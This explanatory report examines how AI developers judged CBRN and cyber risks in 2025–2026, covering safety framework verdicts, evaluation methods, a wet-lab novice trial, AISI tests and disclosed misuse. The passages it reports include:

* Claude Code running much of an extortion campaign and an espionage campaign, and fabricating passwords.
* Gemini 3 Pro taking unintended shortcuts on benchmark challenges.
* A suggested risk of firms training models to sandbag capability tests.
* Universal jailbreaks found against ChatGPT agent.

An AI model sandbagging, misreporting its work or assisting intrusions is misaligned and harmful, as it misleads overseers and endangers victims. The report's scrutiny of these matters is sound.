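Google launched Deep Think with extra safeguards. It trained the model and set up the surrounding systems to withhold answers that would materially assist a CBRN attack, and it limited how much each person could use the model. Software searched past conversations for signs of misuse and passed suspicious ones to human reviewers, including weapons specialists, who could have the account disabled. This monitoring did not happen in real time, so it might catch an attacker only after the model had answered. Google argued that a weapons project would take many conversations, giving the company repeated chances to notice the misuse.

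The Responsibility and Safety Council, Google DeepMind's internal governance body, reviewed a safety case for these measures before launch.

#### A warning that came late

The alert threshold for CBRN was meant to give Google advance notice that a model was nearing the Critical Capability Level. In June, Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the threshold, and Google expected no model to reach the Critical Capability Level before the next regular tests. By 1 August, Google could no longer rule out that Deep Think had reached it, apparently without any earlier model having crossed the alert threshold.

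Google could reply that its rules also call for new tests whenever a model improves exceptionally, and that it tested Deep Think for this reason. The size of the jump is also uncertain, because Google added the exercise with 15 experts for Deep Think and may have found more uplift partly because it tested more thoroughly.

### The November reversal

In November, Google DeepMind reassessed Deep Think in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), writing that later analysis had "confirmed" that the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level for CBRN. It also found that its newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, had not reached even the alert threshold under the revised framework, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Google DeepMind kept its CBRN safeguards despite these findings.

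Gemini 3 Pro's longer answers were generally accurate, but they added little to what was already on the web and lacked the detail that an attacker with low or medium resources would need to act on them. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model found minimal uplift compared with the internet alone, mostly in time saved. Its answers on nuclear topics were accurate and generally actionable, but they also contained little that was new. Google also considered early results from an outside laboratory trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

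Outside testers of chemical and biological risk found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for technically trained users but gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes made them worse off. OpenAI's experts had said something similar about ChatGPT agent in July. If both groups are right, novices, the group that worried OpenAI most, benefited least from these models.

#### Better hacking, the same verdict

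Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges on the key skills benchmark, but it found an unintended shortcut on two of them. Google's specialists examined those attempts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both challenges in the intended way, and counted both as solved. Without them, the score would have been 9 of 12.

Google had expected the benchmark to become too easy, and had ordered a harder one from the same supplier. The original challenges test single tasks, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. The new ones simulate whole attacks, in which the model might have to study a target, break in, map the network and break into a second machine. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 new challenges. Google therefore placed the model above the alert threshold but below the Critical Capability Level.

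Google allowed at least ten attempts at each challenge and counted a single success. If it applied the same rule to the 13 new challenges, all of which Gemini 3 Pro failed, the model must have succeeded much less than half the time at some stages of an attack, or been very poor at connecting them. A model with a 50% chance of success at each of four stages would complete a whole attack in about 6% of attempts. Given ten attempts, it would solve a given challenge nearly half the time, and its chance of failing all 13 would be tiny.

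That is a good reason to think a score of 11 out of 12 overstated what the model could do in a real attack. Outside testers broadly agreed, finding Gemini 3 Pro faster than people at some well-defined tasks but less successful at hard ones.

### Why the hard scores do not form a trend

| Published | Model | Medium challenges solved (of 28) | Hard challenges solved (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | 11 | 4 |
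| May | Gemini 2.5 Pro, May version | 13 | 4 |
| June | Gemini 2.5 Pro, versions up to 5 June | 14 | 6 |
| August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 17 | 4 |
| November | Gemini 3 Pro | Not reported | 11 |

Google reported that Deep Think did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on its revised set of challenges, even though Deep Think's August score looks worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro's June score. Between the two tests, Google had made a few of the challenges more realistic, which also made them harder and lowered the scores of older models. A score of 4 in August may therefore reflect more skill than a score of 6 in June.

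The number of attempts varied as well. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 30 and 50 attempts in June and Deep Think 50 attempts at the hard challenges in August. In November, the number ranged from 10 to 200, depending on the model and the challenge. Extra attempts can raise a score even if the model hasn't improved. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and about an 87% chance in 200.

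The tools changed too. In June the model could run commands and Python scripts. In November it could also search the web.

This makes Google's November comparison hard to interpret. Google wrote that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. The 6 matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in June, not Deep Think's 4 in August. It might come from the easier challenges used in June, or from new tests with more attempts or better tools. The improvement was almost certainly real, because a difference in method is unlikely to raise a score from 4 or 6 to 11. Its size is less certain, partly because one or two lucky successes out of 12 would change the percentage a lot.

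### What changed in the models and what changed in the rules

Google revised its framework on 22 September, after it published its conclusions on Deep Think in August and before it published those on Gemini 3 Pro in November. The models, definitions and tests all changed over that period.

| | CBRN | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Better at questions on laboratory work; no significant change on virology troubleshooting | Much better at hard challenges |
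| Definition | Expected harm in place of the ability to cause mass casualties | Expected harm in place of a tenfold cost saving |
| Tests | New expert exercises and an outside laboratory trial | Older hacking tests dropped; whole attacks added |
| Verdict | From "cannot rule out" to below the alert threshold | At the alert threshold both times |

The lower CBRN verdict reflects a change in how Google judged the model's help, not a decline in the model's knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on laboratory questions, and its virology score was not significantly different. In August, Google's experts found substantial uplift in some parts of an attack, and Google treated this as enough for a warning. In November, its experts found mainly time savings, and Google decided that these would not add enough expected harm to warrant one.

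The new definition probably explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. The November experts also described the uplift itself as minimal, using much the same comparison with the internet. The model they assessed may have been less useful to an attacker than Deep Think, or they may have been harder to impress. Nobody outside Google can tell which explanation is right without the August estimates.

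Deep Think's reassessment is a separate matter because the model had not changed. Google mentioned the updated framework in its verdict on Gemini 3 Pro, but not when it wrote that Deep Think had fallen short. This suggests that it judged Deep Think by the old definition, in which case further study removed the doubt rather than the new definition. The announcement did not describe that study, so the August verdict and its withdrawal both depend heavily on trust in Google's experts.

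Between May and November, Google's models went from solving 4 of 12 hard cyber challenges to solving 11, but the verdict was an alert both times. Google may have raised the alert threshold when it rewrote the definition. Even if it didn't, the verdict has so few levels that most of the progress between the two models doesn't show.

The new definition was also easier to apply to cyber than to CBRN. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, divided each into seven phases, and asked one or two specialists per case what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate. It still used its hacking tests to estimate how much money a model would save attackers, although the new threshold doesn't mention savings. For CBRN, it had far less history to study and described its estimates of harm as "highly uncertain". Withdrawing the biology alarm therefore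 brought Google's verdict closer to the harm it cares about, but also made the verdict depend more on numbers that nobody can check.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the 2026 framework

In early 2026 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro. The new model again reached the alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level, according to its model card as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' documents.

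Google had now reached this conclusion about at least four models. In May 2025 it had thought a model might reach the cyber level within months, but well over six months later none had. Alerts are meant to come early, and the first one may have come very early. But the original warning can't be checked exactly, because Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro and its successor against a different threshold after the September 2025 revision.

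Google changed its framework again in April 2026, adding Tracked Capability Levels in some fields. Flynn and colleagues described these levels as a way to detect less extreme risks sooner.

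## How strong was the evidence behind the two kinds of verdict?

All three companies relied mainly on their own tests. In biology, they mostly asked models questions or had experts judge the answers. In cyber, they gave a model something to attack and checked whether it got in. The "not yet" verdicts on cyber had better evidence than the "cannot rule out" verdicts on biology, because the models had attempted the task and failed. However, "cannot rule out" is also a weaker claim.

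### Questions for biology, exercises for cyber

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight developers' biological tests for Epoch AI, a research organisation. By their count, automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most of the rest was red-teaming, in which experts act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from a model, or planning trials like Anthropic's, and none of it involved work at a laboratory bench.

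A hacking exercise comes closer to the real harm, because a model that retrieves the hidden string has broken into a system. But the exercise's designers made sure the system had a flaw to find, and usually nobody is defending it.

| Method | Why it may exaggerate the danger | Why it may hide some of it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology question sets | Answers may have leaked into the training data, and nobody has to put them into practice | Refusals, poor prompting, or a model that conceals what it knows |
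| Planning trials | A good plan still needs materials and skilled hands | Participants have only days, and less motivation than an attacker |
| Laboratory trials | The organisers supply the laboratory and the materials | Novices may use the model badly, and a real project could take longer |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | Each tests an isolated skill, and one success in many attempts may count | Limits on time, tools and computing power |
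| Simulated networks | No defenders, and the model may start with access | The same limits |

SecureBio, which makes several of the biology question sets, defended them in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*. It conceded that scores can overstate or understate what a model can do, but thought they usually understate it, since a determined user with better tools can get more out of a model than a standard test does. It mainly argued that no other readily available evidence is as cheap, as easy to repeat or as useful for comparing models. Low scores can also help rule out a danger, which is how Anthropic used them, but high scores are much harder to interpret, as Ho and Berg also found.

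By mid-2025, the companies' models beat experts on most of the biology question sets, so the companies could no longer use those sets to rule out danger. The sets had never been able to show that a model was dangerous either, so "cannot rule out" was close to the only verdict they could support. In cyber, models still failed the harder exercises, so a company could still reach a reassuring verdict.

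### The Virology Capabilities Test

The score people most often cited as a reason for concern was o3's on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, where it beat nearly all the experts. The questions are about fixing virology experiments that have gone wrong, and they often include an image. SecureBio tried to write questions that depend on practical knowledge picked up in a laboratory and can't be answered by searching the web. In SecureBio's preferred format, the model has to choose all the correct statements in a list and none of the incorrect ones. With five statements, a blind guess would be right about 3% of the time.

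Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The best model when Ho and Berg wrote in June 2025 was o3, which scored 43.8%. Anthropic had described the test as saturated, meaning too easy to be useful, because its models had passed the expert average. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was probably wrong, since even o3 got more than half the questions wrong.

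They considered the test far more informative than the two other question sets that developers used most. One of those often resembles a science quiz. The other asks models to spot errors that its writers inserted into published protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version.

Even so, the virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a later model, the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. Scores from different developers also may not be comparable. Beam's score, for example, covers only the 107 of 279 questions that have no images.

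The main objection is that answering a question is a different skill from doing the experiment. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, wanted policymakers to stop relying on tests that aren't valid measures of practical ability, and to support realistic experiments with proper controls. The test may also be a poor guide to how much a model would help a novice, who might not know how to write such technical questions and would follow wrong answers that an expert can recognise. OpenAI evidently didn't treat the score as decisive, because it had rated o3 below High.

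### From a written plan to the laboratory bench

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from many developers, found that AI had a large effect on written plans. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate itself would have risen by a smaller factor. For example, if one in five people succeeded with the internet alone, slightly more than half would have succeeded with AI. AISI had also confirmed in a laboratory that some protocols written by AI would work.

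A novice still has to be able to carry out the protocol. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. From late June to late August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use.

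The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). These numbers are so small that two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks in the trial, including two simpler ones outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI somewhat reducing a novice's chances or more than doubling them. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, called the overall pattern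 a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

Growing cells proved easier than the organisers had expected. They had thought it would depend on skills people learn from a teacher, but 55% of participants managed it with the internet alone and 69% with AI. Assembling DNA was much harder. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so participants with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A better model might correct the wrong sequences, so that part of the result may soon be out of date.

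#### What the experts had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the outcome, including superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reported these median forecasts for the share of participants who would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI |
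|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, which matters because the companies' biology verdicts depended heavily on experts' impressions of what a novice could do. Google DeepMind's August verdict on Deep Think rested mainly on fifteen such experts. But the virologists mostly misjudged how hard the work is for anyone, with or without AI. Their median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, which is closer to the trial's pooled estimate than the superforecasters' figure, a doubling.

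Learning the result changed opinions only slightly. The median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### What the trial says about the 2025 precautions

The trial is good evidence against any claim that the models of mid-2025 made novices competent in a laboratory. The models included Claude Opus 4, the first to get ASL-3, and, for roughly the last two weeks, GPT-5. None had the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The control group was also close to the baseline in OpenAI's definition of High, which is a novice with the tools of 2021, because the organisers had blocked even the AI summaries on search engines.

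It is much weaker evidence against the precautions themselves. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few successes had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It would have missed an effect of that size about two times in three. Amodei's estimate for mid-2025 was that models perhaps doubled or tripled the likelihood of success in several areas. A doubling fits comfortably inside the trial's interval for a typical task, and a tripling falls just outside it. (He may have had planning in mind as well as bench work, in which case the trial tested only part of his claim.)

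The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. Its result could therefore overstate or understate how much AI would help an attacker. AI might not help with getting equipment, or it might help more with planning a whole project than with any single technique. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. The trial did not cover people who already have some training, the group that OpenAI's experts thought would benefit most from ChatGPT agent.

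None of this evidence was available when Anthropic and OpenAI made their decisions, and a trial like this could hardly have been finished in time. One of the trial's authors wrote for the AI-testing non-profit METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it. The author suggested running such trials about twice a year alongside the quicker tests, and argued that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary, because good filters take months to develop. Someone who accepts that argument can think both that the May and July precautions were right and that the danger turned out smaller than most experts had feared.

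#### The trial that Google DeepMind cited

In its November report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind cited early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories. This was almost certainly the same trial. Active Site used to be called Panoplia Laboratories, according to METR and to Parry and colleagues, and Hong and colleagues keep their study plan on a Panoplia website. The other details match too. Google described a trial of novices with an internet-only control group. The models tested included Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Frontier Model Forum was a funder. The Forum announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it and Sentinel Bio were funding a large laboratory study, and Hong and colleagues list both among their funders.

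The trial's last session took place on 22 August, three weeks after Google published its verdict on Deep Think. So Google had laboratory evidence in November that it had lacked in August, which may help explain why it became less worried. It listed the trial among its reasons for clearing Gemini 3 Pro, but did not connect the trial with its reassessment of Deep Think. Google also acknowledged in November that tests of models are often "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", especially where practical skill matters. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their precautions through the end of the year, although staff from both had helped design the trial and may have known how it was going.

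### The UK institute's measurements in cyber

AISI, an outside body, ran a set of cyber tests on several developers' models with the same limits, which the companies' own reports do not provide. In December 2025 it reported that models completed about half of its apprentice-level tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Also in 2025, it tested the first model to complete any expert-level task, which usually requires ten years of experience.

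AISI also measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. In the December report it estimated that this time was doubling about every eight months, and described the figure as an upper bound. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI explained that it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. The newer figure covers only the period since late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared, so part of the change may come from leaving out slower years.

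AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If that length doubled every 4.7 months, it would take almost two years to reach eight hours. But by May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, every time. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

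The estimates are rough. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and acknowledged that this leads to underestimates of what the models can do. In its simulated attacks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens, and the newest models' performance was still improving at that limit.

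#### The 32-step attack

The most realistic of AISI's cyber tests with published results for 2025 models is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. AISI had also tested three models from late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, and none of them had finished.

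The network was an easy target because it had no active defenders and models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

This supports the companies' 2025 verdicts of "not yet" fairly well. OpenAI's definition of High includes automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, and a model that can't finish an attack on an undefended network is some way short of that. Google DeepMind's finding is consistent with this, since Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the company's 13 simulated attacks despite its high score on the key skills benchmark. AISI had no stake in either verdict, so its agreement is stronger evidence than another company test would be.

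But AISI's result covers only what models can do alone. Anthropic's informal cyber levels were mostly about how much models helped people who were attacking networks themselves, which the result doesn't measure. The simulated attack is also a poor test of the other part of OpenAI's definition, finding and exploiting new software flaws. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026 as a precaution, and that model didn't finish AISI's attack either. If OpenAI was right to do so, failing the exercise can't prove that a model is safely below High.

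The verdict "not yet" also went out of date quickly. OpenAI said in November that its models would cross the threshold soon, and AISI's figures suggest that this warning was more important than the verdict that they hadn't crossed it yet. Anyone who had planned around an eight-month doubling time would have expected to have much more time than they did.

### Companies that mark their own work

Ho and Berg complained that outsiders could do little more than trust the companies on most of the biology results. In July 2025, after the launch of ChatGPT agent, Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* made the broader complaint that the public was relying on "a frayed patchwork of self-reporting", weak regulation and the companies' good character.

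Outsiders did take part in the process. AISI had early access to ChatGPT agent and found seven universal attacks, which are general ways around its safeguards, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. The fixes improved the safeguards, but AISI's work on them didn't check whether OpenAI had judged the model's abilities correctly. Google DeepMind went a little further in November, saying that its outside testers chose their own methods and that its verdict took their findings into account. But it still decided what the findings meant and published only its own summary of them.

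Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* was more favourable. Teran, who advises the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and for publishing so much detail. But she asked how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would catch a malicious user. Only OpenAI is well placed to answer either question, which somewhat supports the critics. Still, OpenAI disclosed more than xAI, which had released Grok 4 with no safety information a week before ChatGPT agent came out.

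#### No stated pass mark

Readers can't tell whether a test result is reassuring unless they know what result would be worrying. Ho and Berg found that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had clearly stated what result would cause concern on any individual biology test. Anthropic had set several such thresholds, including the unreachable ratio of 5 in its acquisition trial, but hadn't explained where they came from. The companies also rarely ran one another's private tests. Nobody knew how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial, for example, so different verdicts at two companies might reflect differences in their tests more than in their models.

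The usual defence of withholding details is that they could help an attacker. SecureBio made this argument for the tests that most closely resemble a real attack, and suggested showing them privately to outside auditors. Ho and Berg also accepted some secrecy, but pointed out that it can't justify leaving out the highest possible score or how hard the testers had tried to get good answers from the model. SecureBio's better argument was that the right pass mark may be unknowable in advance. It noted that coding models became useful quite suddenly once they were good enough, and that nobody knows where that point lies in biology. If so, a company that published a precise pass mark would be guessing.

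OpenAI was clearer about cyber. Its rule required a model to excel at all three tests, so outsiders could at least see which one GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed.

#### Reasons to reassure and reasons to alarm

Ho and Berg said developers have an incentive to test lightly or report low scores, because a worrying result brings extra safeguards, but they did not accuse any company of acting on that incentive. SecureBio raised the possibility that a firm could train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities while its real abilities kept growing. This becomes more tempting as safety policies make more use of test results.

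Other critics suspect that companies exaggerate danger because it makes their products sound powerful. In 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the evidence on Mythos Preview after sceptics had accused Anthropic of overstating its hacking abilities. Some of them pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests and that no catastrophe had followed its release. AISI's tests showed that Mythos Preview could do things no earlier model had managed. But within weeks GPT-5.5 had also completed the 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, so the sceptics were right that Anthropic's model was not uniquely capable.

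The biology warnings of 2025 had no such outside check until the laboratory trial. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in turning on ASL-3. The tests had made it plausible that an amateur could build a weapon with a model's help, and under Anthropic's policy that was enough to justify the precaution, even though the evidence was not strong.

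## What misuse did the companies report in 2025?

In 2025, Anthropic described two series of real computer break-ins in which Claude carried out much of the hacking. OpenAI and Google reported that hackers used their models too, mostly to speed up familiar tasks. None of the three companies published a case of someone using a model to develop a biological weapon. Their reports cover only misuse that the companies noticed and chose to disclose.

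### One criminal and 17 organisations

In August, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and then threaten to publish it. The targets were at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Anthropic's longer account, *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), reports ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000 and some that were higher. Anthropic did not say how many victims paid.

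Claude Code looked for weak points, collected passwords and helped the criminal get into networks. It also helped decide which data to take, used the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic concluded that one person with this kind of help could do as much damage as a criminal team.

Anthropic called this criminal "sophisticated", and the criminal had given Claude written instructions on which methods to prefer, so the case shows a model helping someone who could already hack to do more. Another case in the same report involved someone closer to the novices in the biology thresholds. A seller with only basic coding skills used Claude to make ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thought the seller could not have built working software without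 Claude.

Anthropic's account of how independently Claude acted in the extortion case changed somewhat. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. By November Anthropic had a more autonomous case to compare it with, and wrote that people had been "very much in the loop" in the extortion case. Both statements could be true if Claude carried out every stage under human direction, but the first suggests that Claude acted much more independently.

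### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

The November case was a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had got into "a handful" of them.

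| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Very little | Chose the targets and built the software that directed Claude |
| Exploring a target | Nearly all the work | Gave the initial instructions |
| Breaking in | Found weaknesses and prepared the attack | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Moving further in | Collected and tested passwords | Approved their use |
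| Taking data | Extracted and sorted it | Decided what to take and keep |

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and that people had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions per attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval.

Anthropic's shorter public summary gives the 80 to 90% as a share of "the campaign", but the full report gives it as a share of tactical operations, the hands-on work of the attack. The figure apparently excludes the work of building the software that directed Claude, so Claude's share of the whole project would have been smaller. Klein told CyberScoop that building this software was the hardest part of the system and took the most human labour.

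Claude often overstated what it had found. It sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

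### Doubts about the campaign

CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* collected several objections. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that identify a particular attacker. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without these traces, other organisations could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. Beaumont added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them.

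Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This addresses the practical complaint for those organisations, but the public still has to rely on Anthropic's account of what happened.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cyber defence agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but she wanted to know which tasks AI had speeded up and which ones standard tools could have done anyway. Anthropic had no measurement of this uplift, though Klein estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. He accepted that the campaign was "not fully automatic", since it still needed a human operator.

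Anthropic acknowledged that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and that their own software "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities". Beaumont thought the ordinary tools made the report less useful, but Anthropic found them worrying because other groups could easily copy the method. A year later, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. If so, Anthropic was right to worry, though this evidence also comes from Anthropic.

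Other sceptics noted that few of the dozens of attempts succeeded, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. But a low success rate matters less if each attempt takes only minutes of the attackers' attention. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own, and suspected that the hackers wanted people to notice. If she is right, the campaign may not be typical of how such groups work.

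The report is fairly good evidence that Claude carried out much of a real intrusion, but much weaker evidence of how far the attackers would have got without Claude.

### OpenAI and Google mostly saw old methods done faster

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in October, says the company had acted against more than 40 networks since February 2024. That total includes scams and covert propaganda as well as hacking. The report's three hacking cases involved accounts linked to Russian-speaking criminals, Korean-language accounts whose activity resembled that of North Korean hackers, and Chinese-language accounts that appeared to serve Chinese intelligence. The users wanted help with tasks such as writing deceptive emails and fixing code.

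OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given these people "novel offensive capabilities". The models refused openly malicious requests, so the users asked for harmless-looking pieces of code that they could probably assemble elsewhere. OpenAI said it could not verify what they did outside its platform.

This finding is weaker than it may sound, because a model could help a hacker substantially without teaching anything new, for example by letting them do the same work in a tenth of the time. Even so, it fits poorly with Anthropic's suggestion that its cases probably reflected how attackers used all the leading models. Anthropic could see only how Claude was used, and OpenAI said that its models had not carried out any of the Russian-speaking criminals' work. The products may explain the difference, since Claude Code can run commands itself and a chatbot can only suggest them.

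Early in the year, Google similarly concluded that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini without finding novel techniques, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun to use malware that calls on an AI model while it is running, for example to write new commands or disguise its own code.

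Google listed five malicious programs with new AI features, and had seen three of them in real operations. One of those three merely contained text meant to mislead AI-based security tools. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, built another and used it against Ukraine. That program relied on Qwen, an openly available model that none of the three companies made. A program that used Gemini to rewrite itself was still experimental and could not yet break into a victim's network.

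So the change Google described had little to do with how capable the best models were. Google also wrote that one suspected Chinese group's use of Gemini resembled what it had seen in January, when attackers were gaining productivity more than new abilities. An Iranian group's use of Gemini backfired when it asked for help with a script that contained the address and encryption key of its own control server, which helped Google disrupt its operation.

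### No comparable disclosure for biology

Before September 2026, as far as Anthropic knew, no private company of any kind had publicly shared evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. In that month's report it described five cases of its own. They involved working scientists whose research could have served either medicine or weapons, and who had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions. Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm. (The New York Times called the cases "potential plots" in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, which is stronger.)

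Inc., a source outside the companies, reported that Indian police arrested a doctor in 2025 over an alleged plan to attack crowded areas with a toxin made from beans. Officials reportedly recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history, but this does not establish how much the chatbot helped.

Hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025, and some received step-by-step answers, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes and some got step-by-step*. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, which US law did not require it to do, as CybersecAsia noted. Asking about a weapon is very different from building one, and some of these people may have been curious or testing the filters. But OpenAI evidently knew of worrying biological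 requests that it left out of its public misuse reports.

The Decoder also reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's system cards, which show that the company continued to treat GPT-5's successors as High in biology through December.

### Why the lack of cases proves little

Biological attacks were rare before chatbots existed, so a year without one is only weak evidence that AI has not increased the risk. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports a few dozen attacks since 1970, most of them fairly small. If the total is about 40, that is roughly 0.7 a year. If attacks occur independently at that rate, about 48% of years would have none, and if AI doubled the rate, about 23% still would. A year without an attack is therefore only about twice as likely if AI has no effect as it is if AI doubles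 the rate. The absence of attacks also doesn't show whether anyone has started preparing one.

Companies can also detect hacking more easily than biological misuse. In both of Anthropic's cases Claude was working inside the victims' networks, so the same records contained some of the misuse and some of the harm. A biology project mostly happens in a laboratory, and the questions sent to a chatbot may look like ordinary research. Klein told The New York Times that nobody announces a wish to build a weapon "in a comic book kind of way". Even the people doing the work may not know its purpose. Anthropic gave the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

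One of the 2026 cases shows how such work could escape the filters. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a dangerous virus over several weeks, using Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had released both models in 2025 without ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic judged that the models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and planning. The public record does not rule out similar projects in 2025 that went unnoticed.

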